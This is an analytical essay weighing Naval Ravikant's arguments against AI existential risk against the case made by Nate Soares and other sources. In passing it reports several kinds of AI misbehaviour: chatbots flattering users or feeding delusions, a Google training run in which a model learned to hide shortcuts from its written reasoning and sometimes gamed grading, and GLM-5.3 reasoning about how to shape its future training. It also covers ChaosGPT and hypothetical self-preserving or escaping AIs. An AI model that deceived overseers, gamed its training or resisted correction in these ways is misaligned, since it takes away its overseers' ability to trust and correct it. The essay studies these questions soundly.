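# Naval Ravikant's public statements against AI existential-risk arguments

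## Naval Ravikant and the argument he rejects

Naval Ravikant is an American entrepreneur and investor who has argued, mostly in short posts on X (formerly Twitter) and on his own podcast, that artificial intelligence will not escape human control and destroy humanity. He rejects the view that AI carries an existential risk, meaning that it could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Ravikant is neither an AI researcher nor a policy maker. His statements get attention because he has a large following in the technology business and because he states in a line or two objections that other people make at length.

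Ravikant moved from New Delhi to New York at the age of nine, took degrees in computer science and economics at Dartmouth College, and in 1999 co-founded Epinions, a consumer review site. In 2010 he co-founded AngelList, a platform where start-ups find investors and staff, and he is still its chairman. He invested early in Uber, Postmates and Yammer. By the time the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2020) interviewed him, he had made more than 100 investments, including one in Twitter, where he had almost a million followers and followed nobody. On his podcast, Naval, he talks mostly with Babak Nivi, his co-founder at AngelList. In a July 2025 episode he said that being an investor had not satisfied him, and he called his current company, Impossible, "a very difficult project". *‘Nothing Ever Happens’ Is Over* (Naval, 2026), from the following May, describes a small firm with a co-founder as chief executive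 and separate hardware, software and AI people. Ravikant therefore has money in technology and a working interest in AI, so a long halt to AI development could cost him money, though this does not show whether his arguments are right.

### The argument in four steps

Arguments that AI poses an existential risk vary widely in strength. One of the bluntest comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. He wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In October 2025, the podcaster Spencer Greenberg asked Soares the title question of *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025). Soares answered that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like modern methods and the present level of understanding, "would be a death sentence".

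The reasoning behind that answer runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become better than people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Their goals differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Most goals, whatever their content, give a capable agent reasons to keep itself running and to gather resources and power.
4. People fail to notice the problem, or fail to correct it, before the AI is too strong to stop.

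If all four hold, the AI uses the world's resources for its own ends and people die along the way.

The system in the first step is a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Many who worry about superintelligence expect it to follow quickly from AGI, because an AGI could also do AI research. In the fast version, called runaway AI, a system improves itself or gains power faster than people can correct it. The argument does not strictly need the fast version, since slow progress would lead to the same outcome if nobody learned to set the systems' goals along the way.

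Setting those goals is the problem of alignment, which means making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend. (Some writers use the term for the wider aim of matching human values.) Soares argues that developers cannot yet align AIs because of how they build them. They write a procedure that uses vast amounts of data to adjust a huge set of numbers until the system predicts the data well. Then they adjust it further with example answers, human ratings and rewards for reasoning that reaches correct solutions. Soares says they understand the procedure but not the system it produces, so he calls AIs "grown rather than crafted".

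Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well, and a liking for sweet and fatty food served that purpose when honeycomb was the richest food available, but not once people had invented Oreos. Selection also favoured reproduction, yet people invented birth control. In both cases, the gap between what selection favoured and what people wanted stayed nearly invisible until they had the technology to act on their wants. Soares thinks chatbots already show glimpses of the same gap. When asked in the abstract what to do with a user who shows signs of psychosis, they answer that the person should get some sleep. In real conversations, some of them have fed the delusion instead, against their makers' wishes.

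Greenberg pressed him on this, arguing that it is surely encouraging that each generation of models has been easier to direct than the last. Soares replied that one would expect good behaviour in training both from an AI that cares about the right things and from one with odd drives that happen to coincide with the right things for now, so only cases where the two would behave differently are informative. This is partly right, but if models had grown harder to direct with each generation, Soares could fairly have counted that as evidence for his view, so the improvement must be at least slight evidence against it. The analogy is also imperfect, because AI companies test a model, change its training and try again, whereas nobody tested early humans for a taste for birth control and adjusted the process accordingly. The real disagreement is over whether companies can keep doing this with a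 system cleverer than the testers.

The third step is called instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive and gain resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, explains it with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has no instincts or fear of death, but it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot with only that goal has a reason to prevent this. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, since they help with almost any goal.

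The argument therefore does not assume malice. Greenberg summed it up as the danger of powerful minds without good intentions. Soares accepted the gist, but said that if the AIs do not care about people at all and have other uses for the world's resources, "we tend to die as a side effect". Pointing out that machines have no biological urge to survive does not by itself answer the argument, because a machine's reason to survive comes from its goal. Instrumental convergence does not establish how strongly any actual system will act on such reasons. A system that gives real weight to human correction, or that works on one short task and then stops, has much less reason to resist. How training shapes a system in these respects has to be determined by experiment.

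On the fourth step, Soares argues that a programmer can find and change a faulty line in ordinary software, but there is no such line to change when an AI tries to escape from a test environment. He gives two examples of companies failing to fix behavior they disliked. OpenAI found that ChatGPT was flattering its users too much and added a standing instruction to stop, which largely did not work. Elon Musk's company retrained its chatbot Grok to be less "woke", and Grok began calling itself MechaHitler.

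The first of these can support either side. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version within days, in April 2025, and restored an older one. This crude correction worked because the company still controlled the machines and the model did nothing to prevent it. The step therefore depends on the ones before it, because an AI with harmless goals would not need to be stopped, and a weak one with bad goals could not prevent people from stopping it.

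Someone can reject the conclusion by rejecting only one of the argument's four steps, but it matters a great deal which one. A person who thinks superintelligence is a century away can still agree with Soares about what it would do. Ravikant disputed the first step in 2019, and by 2026 he was also arguing on his podcast that AI will not turn on people by itself.

### What he said in 2019

In March 2019, well before ChatGPT, Ravikant recorded a conversation about the end of the world with Rob Reid, a novelist and technology entrepreneur. Ars Technica later republished it. Play Podcasts lists the original as "End Games", a two-part interview on *The After On Podcast*, released on 19 and 21 March and lasting about two hours and twenty minutes in total.

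The subject was mass killing by individuals. In his description of the second part, Reid wrote that a rampage killer with a knife can kill a few people, one with a gun dozens, and one with an airliner far more, and he asked what future technology would make possible. He called a killer with such technology "The Ender". He and Ravikant had wondered whether to release the conversation, in case it gave someone ideas. Reid justified releasing it on the grounds that bad actors already have ideas and that people avert cataclysms only by facing them. Neither description mentions AI or separates Ravikant's opinions from Reid's. They show that Ravikant was willing to spend hours discussing a catastrophic risk from technology, but not whether he believed AI could escape control.

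His appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast less than three months later provides a better record of that. According to Sonix's automated transcript, *Joe Rogan Experience #1309*, he told Rogan that general AI was nowhere close: "Not in our lifetimes." He knew he was contradicting some very famous people, and he put the burden of proof on them.

Ravikant had several reasons. He said that the AI of the day did pattern recognition and was not close to creative thinking, that nobody understood how the brain works, and that nobody had modeled even an amoeba. Researchers who hoped to copy the brain treated each neuron as a switch that is on or off, he argued, but a neuron is a cell whose internal machinery probably does some of the computing. He had seen estimates that simulating one cell almost perfectly would take 50 years of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip),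 and that building a brain out of such cells would take perhaps 100. He also doubted that general intelligence exists, because every intelligence develops within some environment and gets its feedback from it. Programs had beaten the best human players at Go, but he said that Go is a closed game with fixed rules and that skill at it does not carry over to writing great poetry.

Rogan found the weak point in Ravikant's argument when he asked what would happen if somebody built a thing with a brain's abilities without building a physical brain. Ravikant didn't answer the question and went back to how efficiently nature had packed so much into three pounds of tissue. Most of his timetable depended on copying biology in detail, but the language models of the next few years wrote poems and computer code without doing that.

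While discussing automation and jobs with Rogan in that conversation, Ravikant made a remark that fits poorly with his later reputation. He said that an AI able to program as well as humans or better would have taken over the world. "That's the end of the human species," he added, before saying that he did not expect it. So in 2019 he rejected the premise but accepted something very close to the conclusion that Soares draws from it. He did not say why programming should be the threshold. He was most likely thinking of a runaway process, in which an AI that can write software can write a better AI.

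AI agents now write software on request, and no takeover has followed. In the May 2026 episode of Naval, Ravikant imagined a bright kid with a coding agent building all the software that a hardware maker needs. On the timing of AGI, he had moved from flat denial to saying he did not know. He described current AI as "jagged", strong in some places and weak in others, and poor at reasoning across text, images and other kinds of input. He could not say whether it would reach AGI, though he noted that people inside the leading laboratories believe it will.

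In the same episode, Ravikant still held the worry he had shared with Reid, and it now included AI. Few people in the past had both the expertise and the access to make a biological weapon. He argued that AI will multiply their number much as it has multiplied the number of people who can produce software, which he called "a pretty scary thought". The same systems could help design vaccines and treatments, but he expects medical regulation to hold back the defenders, and he fears that regulators will loosen the rules only in an emergency. He said something similar about drones, which he thinks extend the logic of mutually assured destruction to individuals. In each case a human chooses to kill, so Ravikant can consistently see serious danger in AI while rejecting the argument about runaway AI.

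### Spring 2023

Until 2023, the debate about AI and extinction was mainly among specialists, though it occasionally came up on podcasts like Rogan's. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, all signed it. The signatories cited risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation, and wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules.

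Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, as he explained in an article for *Time* on 29 March. He expected that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should track the specialised chips and be willing to destroy a data centre with an air strike if it broke the ban. A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing the next day. On Twitter, opponents quoted the air strikes more than any other detail, and "doomer" became their usual word for anyone who thought such a catastrophe from AI was likely.

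A third text, published at the end of May, was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who did not intend to shut their companies down. The podcaster Jim Rutt still quoted the sentence when he interviewed Soares about the book.

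Within about ten weeks, the public had seen a request for a six-month pause, a demand for a permanent halt backed by force, and a statement of concern with no policy attached. People could accept one and reject the others. Rutt, for instance, took the danger seriously enough to discuss with Soares a treaty against the race to superintelligence, but tentatively thought the treaty was a mistake. These distinctions were mostly lost in posts of a sentence or two, where an attack on "the doomers" could be aimed at any of the three.

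## His posts on why AI alignment is impossible or unnecessary

Ravikant's written case against alignment consists of two short remarks, both taken here from Quotewise, a website that collects quotations. In the first, he argues that an AGI cannot be aligned "any more than a human can", and that anything less than an AGI "can be trivially controlled" and so does not need alignment. The second reads: "Aligning AI is impossible because aligning the humans building AI is impossible."

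The site gives no date for either remark and no link to X, so the wording is second-hand, and it is unclear what Ravikant was responding to or whether he qualified the remarks in the same thread. The original posts have not turned up, nor has a direct reply from a safety researcher or any dated post by Ravikant from 2023 to 2025 on runaway AI or open models. In Naval Podcast's *A Motorcycle for the Mind* (2026), Nivi read out two of Ravikant's older posts about AI, but both concerned work. In one, from 9 February 2025, Ravikant wrote that no entrepreneur worries about an AI taking their job. Other people have made similar arguments about alignment at greater length, though, and others have criticized those arguments, so it is still possible to test the reasoning.

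### The first remark as a dilemma

Written out in full, the first remark has three premises:

1. Every AI either is an AGI or is not.
2. If it is an AGI, people cannot align it any more than they can align a human.
3. If it is not an AGI, people can easily control it, so they do not need to align it.

If all three are true, alignment is never both possible and necessary, so research on it is wasted effort. To show that AI is safe, Ravikant also needs the premise that an unaligned AGI would be no more dangerous than an unaligned person. He does not state this premise in the remark, but it is his main disagreement with people like Soares.

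The first premise is true whatever "AGI" means, but the other two depend on different meanings of the word. The usual definition concerns only the range of work a system can do. It doesn't require the system to have wishes of its own or to resist instructions, so the second premise needs an argument.

Ravikant probably has something more demanding in mind. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and Ravikant says the same of humans on his podcast. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a real AGI would be a person and a universal explainer, and that making language models bigger will not produce one.

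This definition makes the second premise seem much more plausible, since a person with a mind of its own may well refuse to be told what to want. But it makes Ravikant's third premise, that people can trivially control everything else, harder to believe, because "everything else" now includes any system that is not a person, even one that beats all humans at programming, persuasion and breaking into computers.

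Even a simple program can escape its maker's control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It had almost no intelligence, but it spread far more aggressively than Morris had intended and disabled thousands of machines. How hard a system is to control depends on what it can do and what it has access to, not only on its general intelligence.

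### Would an AGI be like an unaligned human?

Ravikant concedes more than he seems to with the words "any more than a human can", because parents, schools, employers and courts do align people to some degree. Most adults do most of what their jobs require, and very few commit murder. An AGI as well behaved as an ordinary nurse would be a great success for alignment research.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes roughly this standard. Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, calls an agent's alignment bounded if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it is not the best possible. He thinks people should expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

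Minai thinks perfect alignment is unachievable because safety and usefulness conflict. A safe agent is obedient, honest and transparent, while a useful one acts without constant guidance, makes its own plans, imagines situations that have not happened and keeps learning. Minai argues that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all of these abilities, because otherwise it would keep making bad choices or asking for instructions. But an agent that can plan and imagine can also deceive, and one that keeps learning may lose the good behaviour it was built with.

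This is a good defence of Ravikant's second premise, but it relies partly on Minai's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf". An agent defined as serving itself will not be fully submissive. Whether a system could do the whole range of human work without serving itself is a question of fact, which a definition cannot settle.

Even if the second premise is true, an AGI might escape most of the limits that unaligned people face. Unaligned people do limited damage mostly because other people stop them. One person is roughly as strong and clever as the next, has to sleep, and needs others for food and protection. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who may refuse to shoot. Minai expects that an AGI could have far more memory and processing power than a human, direct access to computer networks, and the ability to copy its mind and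 improve it quickly. It would not have family ties or age as animals do.

Rough equality of power is the most doubtful part of the comparison. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which states the views of Soares's institute, argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level. Its example is Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Ravikant objected in 2019 that Go is a closed game. That is a fair objection to using Go to predict how fast AI will improve at other things, but it gives no reason to expect AI to stop at about the level of a clever human, and the comparison with humans is reassuring only if AI does stop there.

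*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* also points out that people have had thousands of years to learn how human intelligence goes wrong and still have not worked out how to get along. AI has a different mix of strengths and changes much faster.

Someone who accepts the second premise can still argue that people would be safe. *On the Impossibility of AI Alignment*, a blog post from April 2023, does so without mentioning Ravikant. The post argues that alignment looks completely impossible, partly because a slight error in an AI's goals could be disastrous and partly because people disagree about what the goals should be. But it also argues that people already live with weak superintelligences, namely corporations and governments. Nike, for example, is far more powerful than any of its customers and puts profit above any human value. Its customers manage because they can buy from Adidas instead, and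 both companies want their money.

The author therefore suggests making several AIs compete, which should be easier than designing one with perfect goals, and watching how far the second-best system lags behind the best. A small gap would mean that no system is pulling far ahead of the others. The author doubts that any AI could suddenly become a hundred times more capable, but admits having no good ideas for what to do if one did.

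Rivalry between AIs is the most promising way to fill the gap in Ravikant's argument, but it would protect people only while the AIs need something from them. Nike's workers and customers are human, so its rivalry with Adidas tends to benefit humans. Competition among car makers did not benefit horses. If AIs came to do most of their business with one another, their rivalry would not protect people.

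Without some such protection, the second premise is a reason not to build an AGI at all. Minai accepts something very close to this premise and writes that if AGI agents become much more intelligent than people, people must either live with the risk "or hope that true AGI never comes to pass". Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban even though he thinks humanity could in principle survive building a superhuman AI, given far more preparation. Someone who believed that no amount of preparation could work would have an even stronger reason to support the ban.

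### Is anything less than an AGI easy to control?

Whether the third premise is true depends on what "control" means. If it means being able to switch the system off, the premise was close to true of the chatbots of 2023. If it means getting the system to do what people want, it means much the same as alignment, and even those chatbots needed a good deal of alignment. After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with another question. OpenAI needed further rounds of training to turn such a model into ChatGPT, using a technique that alignment researchers had helped develop. ChatGPT, the product that made AI risk a public subject, therefore needed alignment to be of much use, even though it was not an AGI.

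Minai compares the further training to civilising an adult raised by wolves, and calls the result a thin veneer that users can get through with the right prompts. Minai also cites research by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who reported that as language models grow, they develop coherent values that their makers did not choose, in some cases ranking themselves above humans. Such findings depend on which questions researchers think to ask, so they are better evidence that unintended values exist than that researchers have found them all.

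*On the Impossibility of AI Alignment* proposes that developers build "restricted" AIs, which provably obey a few rules whatever their goals are. As a first test, it suggests proving that a complicated thousand-line program can never print the word "paperclip", and it says that even this was more or less beyond anyone's ability in 2023. That is too pessimistic, since in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of an operating system, almost 9,000 lines long, does what its specification requires. However, their proof took about twenty person-years and covered a program that people had written line by line, which is much easier to verify than a language model.

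Newer and more serious evidence against the third premise comes from the AI companies themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

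If the Axios report is right, these models are not trivially controlled, although difficulty containing a model in a test is far from losing control of the world, and the tests exist to find such problems early. Ravikant could reply that the models must therefore be AGIs, but then two companies already have AGIs that, by his own second premise, nobody can align.

### Whose intentions, and whose values?

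The second remark conflates making an AI do what a particular person intends with getting people to agree on what it should do. Universal agreement is hopeless, and the first task doesn't require it. Governments disagree about where missiles should land, but a well-made missile still lands where its owner aims it. Soares fears that developers will fail at the first task, so a superintelligence will do something neither its makers nor their rivals wanted. Ending human disagreement would not prevent that failure.

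Ravikant's point is much stronger when an instruction does not cover the situation. Minai argues that no one can specify a goal completely enough to rule out every harmful way of reaching it, and that an agent in a changing world has to choose many of its own intermediate goals.

Suppose a nursing home tells its robot attendant to make sure residents take their medicine, and one resident refuses. Her daughter wants the robot to insist, the doctor thinks one missed dose does not matter, and the manager who gave the instruction never considered the case. The robot has to weigh the resident's freedom against her health. It cannot look up the answer in an agreed set of human values because, as Minai says, nobody can rigorously define a unique one. An AI that tries to follow one person's intentions will therefore keep running into questions on which people disagree, at least in any job that needs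 judgement.

This is a good argument against perfect alignment but a weak one against alignment that is good enough, because human attendants deal with such refusals every day and mostly behave acceptably. It also has little to do with extinction, because although the daughter, the doctor and the manager want different things, none wants the resident dead, and an AI that faithfully served any of them would not wipe out humanity.

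The remark may instead be about how the builders treat one another, a danger that would remain even if alignment worked. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that developers succeed in making AGIs that follow human orders. Many groups then acquire one unless somebody forcibly prevents it, and each AGI can soon improve itself. The author compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others even though all would be better off if nobody did. People in real conflicts often cooperate because they expect to meet again and can punish a betrayal later. Here the first to attack probably wins, so the others may never get a chance to punish the attacker. The author knows of good arguments that this outcome is not inevitable but still finds it frighteningly likely.

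Ravikant seems to worry more about too few people having AI than too many. According to *Advisor · NR*, a web page that turns his statements into advice, he said on the All-In podcast in February 2025 that he was scared of what the very small number of people who control AI would do to everyone else. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam shares this fear. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk, and that spreading AI widely is safer than keeping a few models under tight control.

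Spreading AI widely guards against a single group taking over, but it also creates the many-sided contest that could end in a first strike. Which danger is worse depends largely on whether the same AI helps attackers or defenders more. Ravikant himself expects regulation to hold defenders back, at least on biological weapons.

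## His 2026 case that AI will not turn on people by itself

Ravikant made his fullest statement about AI on 19 February 2026, in the Naval Podcast episode *A Motorcycle for the Mind*. Most of its 52 minutes concern coding, jobs and learning, and he never answers people like Soares step by step. He gives his reasons for not fearing AI itself in passing, some of them while explaining why an AI cannot do an entrepreneur's job. He argues that the market favours obedient AIs, that AIs have no desires that could set them against people, and that people can understand anything an AI could think of, while AIs lack human creativity.

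At the start of the episode, he asked listeners to be charitable to anyone who talks about the future. He said critics with hindsight have no basis for calling someone wrong unless they made risky, narrow predictions of their own. That standard is too strict, since a person can find a flaw in an argument without predicting anything, but it would be unfair to blame him for not foreseeing what happened the following autumn. No direct reply to the episode from a safety researcher has been found.

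### People run only the AIs they find useful

Ravikant said that AI evolves according to people's needs because of the free market in AI. People start up an AI only if it is useful to them, so AIs are under pressure "to be useful, to be obsequious, to do what we want". This is selection pressure, which means that a market or training process tends to keep AI systems with some traits and drop the rest. He accepts that malicious AI exists, but he thinks the malice comes from the user, as with a dog whose owner has trained it to attack, and he said he worries about "unaligned humans with AI".

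The dog example supports his case better than he showed. People turned wolves into animals that most families trust around their children, without any theory of how a wolf's mind works. This somewhat weakens Soares's comparison with evolution, which had no breeder. But the traits breeders select for can bring others that nobody wanted. Pug breeders selected for flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe.

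People who choose between AIs also select for qualities they can see. Suppose a man asks two chatbots about his plan to put his savings into a restaurant. One tells him that the rent is too high for the number of tables, and the other tells him that the idea is brilliant. He will probably keep using the second one, and he won't find out about the rent until a year later. Ravikant himself said that AIs keep telling users how right and how smart they are because that is what most people want. He took the flattery as a sign that selection works. It does work, but in this case it favours the flattering chatbot over the more useful one.

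He has a partial answer, which he gave while discussing which models to pay for. Mistakes in the real world have such serious consequences, he said, that a model that is right 92% of the time is worth almost infinitely more than one that is right 88% of the time. Buyers who think like this will punish an AI for being wrong, at least on questions where they eventually learn the truth. Even so, Ravikant puts almost all his queries to four AIs and compares their answers, and he sometimes dismisses an answer because he knows what pressures the trainers were under. This sensible habit catches errors peculiar to one model, but it will not catch a fault that all four share because their makers trained them to please the same kind of user.

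*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a model appeared to behave better than it did. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so at least part of what the model had learned was not to mention them. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

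Nobody at Google wanted a model that hides things, and no malicious user had asked for one, so the run is a counterexample to the idea that bad behaviour in an AI must come from a bad person. It is a minor counterexample, because taking a shortcut in training is much less serious than attacking someone, and Google must have had some way to detect shortcuts besides reading the model's account of them, since it counted the hidden ones. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Ravikant can fairly cite the lack of sabotage. Selection seems to produce systems that behave well most of the time and misbehave mostly where people check least, which is a serious problem if AIs take on work that people cannot check.

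In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil both think that AIs more competent than any human expert could arrive before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agree on much else, but one important difference is how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice, if future ones far outnumber and outthink people. Ravikant's argument explains why current AIs are nice, but it is a reason to expect the same of later ones only if people are still selecting them.

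Ravikant himself described a future in which an AI's customers might not be human. If AIs became entrepreneurs, he said, they would probably serve other AIs or work under the control of a human entrepreneur. An AI whose customers are AIs has to be useful to AIs. This already happens on a smaller scale when an agent with a large job starts other agents to do parts of it. The person who ordered the job may never look at those agents. Market pressure depends on whether the whole job pleased the customer, so it is a much weaker check on any one agent.

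### An AI wants nothing

Ravikant's second argument is that an AI has no agency of its own because it has no desires, survival instinct or drive to replicate. He was discussing entrepreneurs, who he believes have "extreme agency", but the argument also bears on whether an AI would ever turn on people. He tied it to one of his more popular posts, in which he wrote that the only true test of intelligence is whether you get what you want out of life. He said an AI fails this test instantly because it does not want anything, and that "AI's desires are programmed by the human controlling it."

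He then relaxed the test and imagined a person who wants something and sends an AI to get it. The AI might trade stocks for its owner, write posts to make its owner famous, or whisper lines to a man on a date through an earpiece. In each of these contests, the AI has to outmanoeuvre other people. Ravikant expects the advantage to disappear because everyone will have an AI. He expects the woman on the date, for example, to have an earpiece too, through which her AI will tell her which of the man's lines came from a machine.

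That works for dating, where both sides can buy the same earpiece. It works less well when one side has a much better system. Ravikant conceded in the same conversation that early adopters have a huge edge, and a company that keeps its strongest model to itself can use it before anyone else.

The bigger difficulty for him is that his trading AI's motives are already enough for the existential-risk argument. It pursues a goal against opposition without feelings about money, just as a chess program defends its king without fearing death. Instrumental convergence requires only that, as with Russell's coffee robot. Ravikant could say that an AI that answers one question and stops has little to protect, but fewer and fewer systems fit that description because agents now work on a single task for hours or days.

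His remarks about consciousness show the same difficulty more clearly. If an AI imitated everything that humans do, he said, some people would call it conscious, others would call it an imitation machine, and there would be no way to tell which it was. But then a conscious AI and an imitation would act the same way, including when somebody tried to turn them off, so the imitation's lack of feeling would not protect people. Ravikant also called today's AIs "extremely good imitators". They learn mostly from human writing, which is full of people who refuse to be killed, replaced or overruled. Developers can try to train this out of a model, but that is alignment work, which Ravikant thinks is either impossible or unnecessary.

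In October 2026, Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The paper describes a Chinese model that occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model that takes this into account can give an answer for its effect on later models rather than because it is the best answer. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

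This behaviour, though only occasional, shows that a model can reason about preserving its goals without anything that Ravikant would recognise as a survival instinct. He could reasonably take it as good news, since the model was apparently trying to be loyal, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. For example, a model might wrongly believe that its developers want it to finish every task whatever the consequences. When they try to train this out, it may give the answers they are looking for while keeping the old goal, and may believe that it is helping them. It is hard to say how often models do this, because people learn of it mainly from the models' written reasoning, which can leave out a great deal, as Google's training run showed.

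This argument also conflicts with Ravikant's own main fear, which is unaligned humans with AI. If an AI takes its desires from whoever controls it, a malicious person can give it the desire to survive and spread. Somebody tried something close to this in April 2023 with ChaosGPT, an agent whose assigned goals included destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about nuclear weapons, posted a few threats on Twitter and got no further, because the model behind it was weak. A strong model with the same instructions might be able to copy itself to machines its owner does not control. By then it would not matter that the wish to survive came from a human. Anyone with Ravikant's fear therefore also has to worry about AI that no human controls, since some unaligned humans may release it on purpose.

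### Can people understand whatever an AI thinks of?

Nivi introduced the third argument. He said that even an ordinary calculator is superintelligent in the sense that it does things no human can do. But he did not believe AIs would have ideas that people cannot understand, because people can always ask questions about an idea. Ravikant agreed, because he thinks humans are universal explainers. He said a human can model in their head anything the known laws of physics allow.

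This idea comes from Deutsch, who set it out in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He has been a guest on the *Naval* podcast, and Summify, a site that makes machine summaries of podcasts, also lists episodes called *The Deutsch Files* from January and October 2024. His argument rests on a comparison with computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. An old laptop could therefore run a supercomputer's weather forecast if it had enough storage and time. Deutsch argues that there is a similar threshold for explaining things, that humans have crossed it, and that there is no higher one. Another mind might be faster or remember more, he says, but it could not have a kind of thought that people are unable to follow. People can use computers to make up for their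 limits in speed and memory.

Turing proved his result, but Deutsch's extension of it to understanding is a conjecture. It is attractive because people have understood quantum theory and the inside of stars with brains that didn't evolve to do so. Nobody knows whether every explanation can be broken into pieces small enough for a human to take in, but suppose Deutsch is right.

His claim is about what people can eventually understand, but safety depends on what they understand in time. A chess program that examines ten million positions a second gets through 100 million in ten seconds. A person could go through the same positions by hand and see exactly why the program chose its move, but at one position a minute, without sleep, this would take about 190 years. Players understand many computer moves much sooner by finding the general idea, but they tend to do so after they have lost. Similarly,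 an AI could break into a bank or a power station using methods people are able to understand, as long as it finished before the defenders understood what it was doing.

Nivi's remedy, asking questions, helps only if the answers are honest. Ravikant described having an AI break down a difficult paper again and again until he understands it. That method works well for learning physics, because a reader can check the physics against other books, but it is a poor way to find out whether the AI has left something out.

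The podcast returned to this subject in July 2026, in an episode called *Live in the Future* with a chapter of almost four minutes titled "Will AI Outsmart us?". Summify's *Riding AGI, AI Anxiety, Who Funded COVID, Defending Taiwan, and California Empire*, a machine summary of that month's podcast, mentions a discussion of whether AI will surpass human intelligence as each tenfold increase in computing power brings new abilities. It also mentions an argument that people will stay essential because they supply the desires that motivate and guide the machines. That would fit what Ravikant said in February, but the summary does not identify the speakers, so it is no evidence that he made the argument. The argument explains why AIs would need people to give them aims, but not how people would stop a cleverer system that was pursuing an aim badly.

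### Creativity and the proofs of 2026

In the February episode, Nivi also brought up the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which AI had begun to solve. Nivi did not count this as creativity because he thought the solutions were already in the model, in the sense that a mechanical process could produce them by "turning the crank". Ravikant partly agreed, saying that the pieces of a solution were probably scattered across several languages and branches of mathematics and that the AI had put them together. But he asked whether human brains might also be turning a crank.

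Ravikant disagreed with Steve Jobs's description of creativity as just putting things together. He said real creativity means finding an answer that was not foreseeable from the question and from what people already knew, so anyone who searched for it by guessing would be guessing until the end of time. He admitted that few humans ever do this, and he did not think AI was doing it. He also thought AI was nowhere near inventing entirely new scientific theories that turn out to be true, and that more computing power would not get current models there without some breakthrough. "I could be wrong," he added, because AIs had been very surprising.

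They surprised people again less than seven months later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of work for a single agent if all of them ran throughout. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force.

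Someone who shares Ravikant's view could answer that the main idea was human. Live Science also reported a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Until the dispute is settled, the Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of how much AI can do with an approach than of who came up with it.

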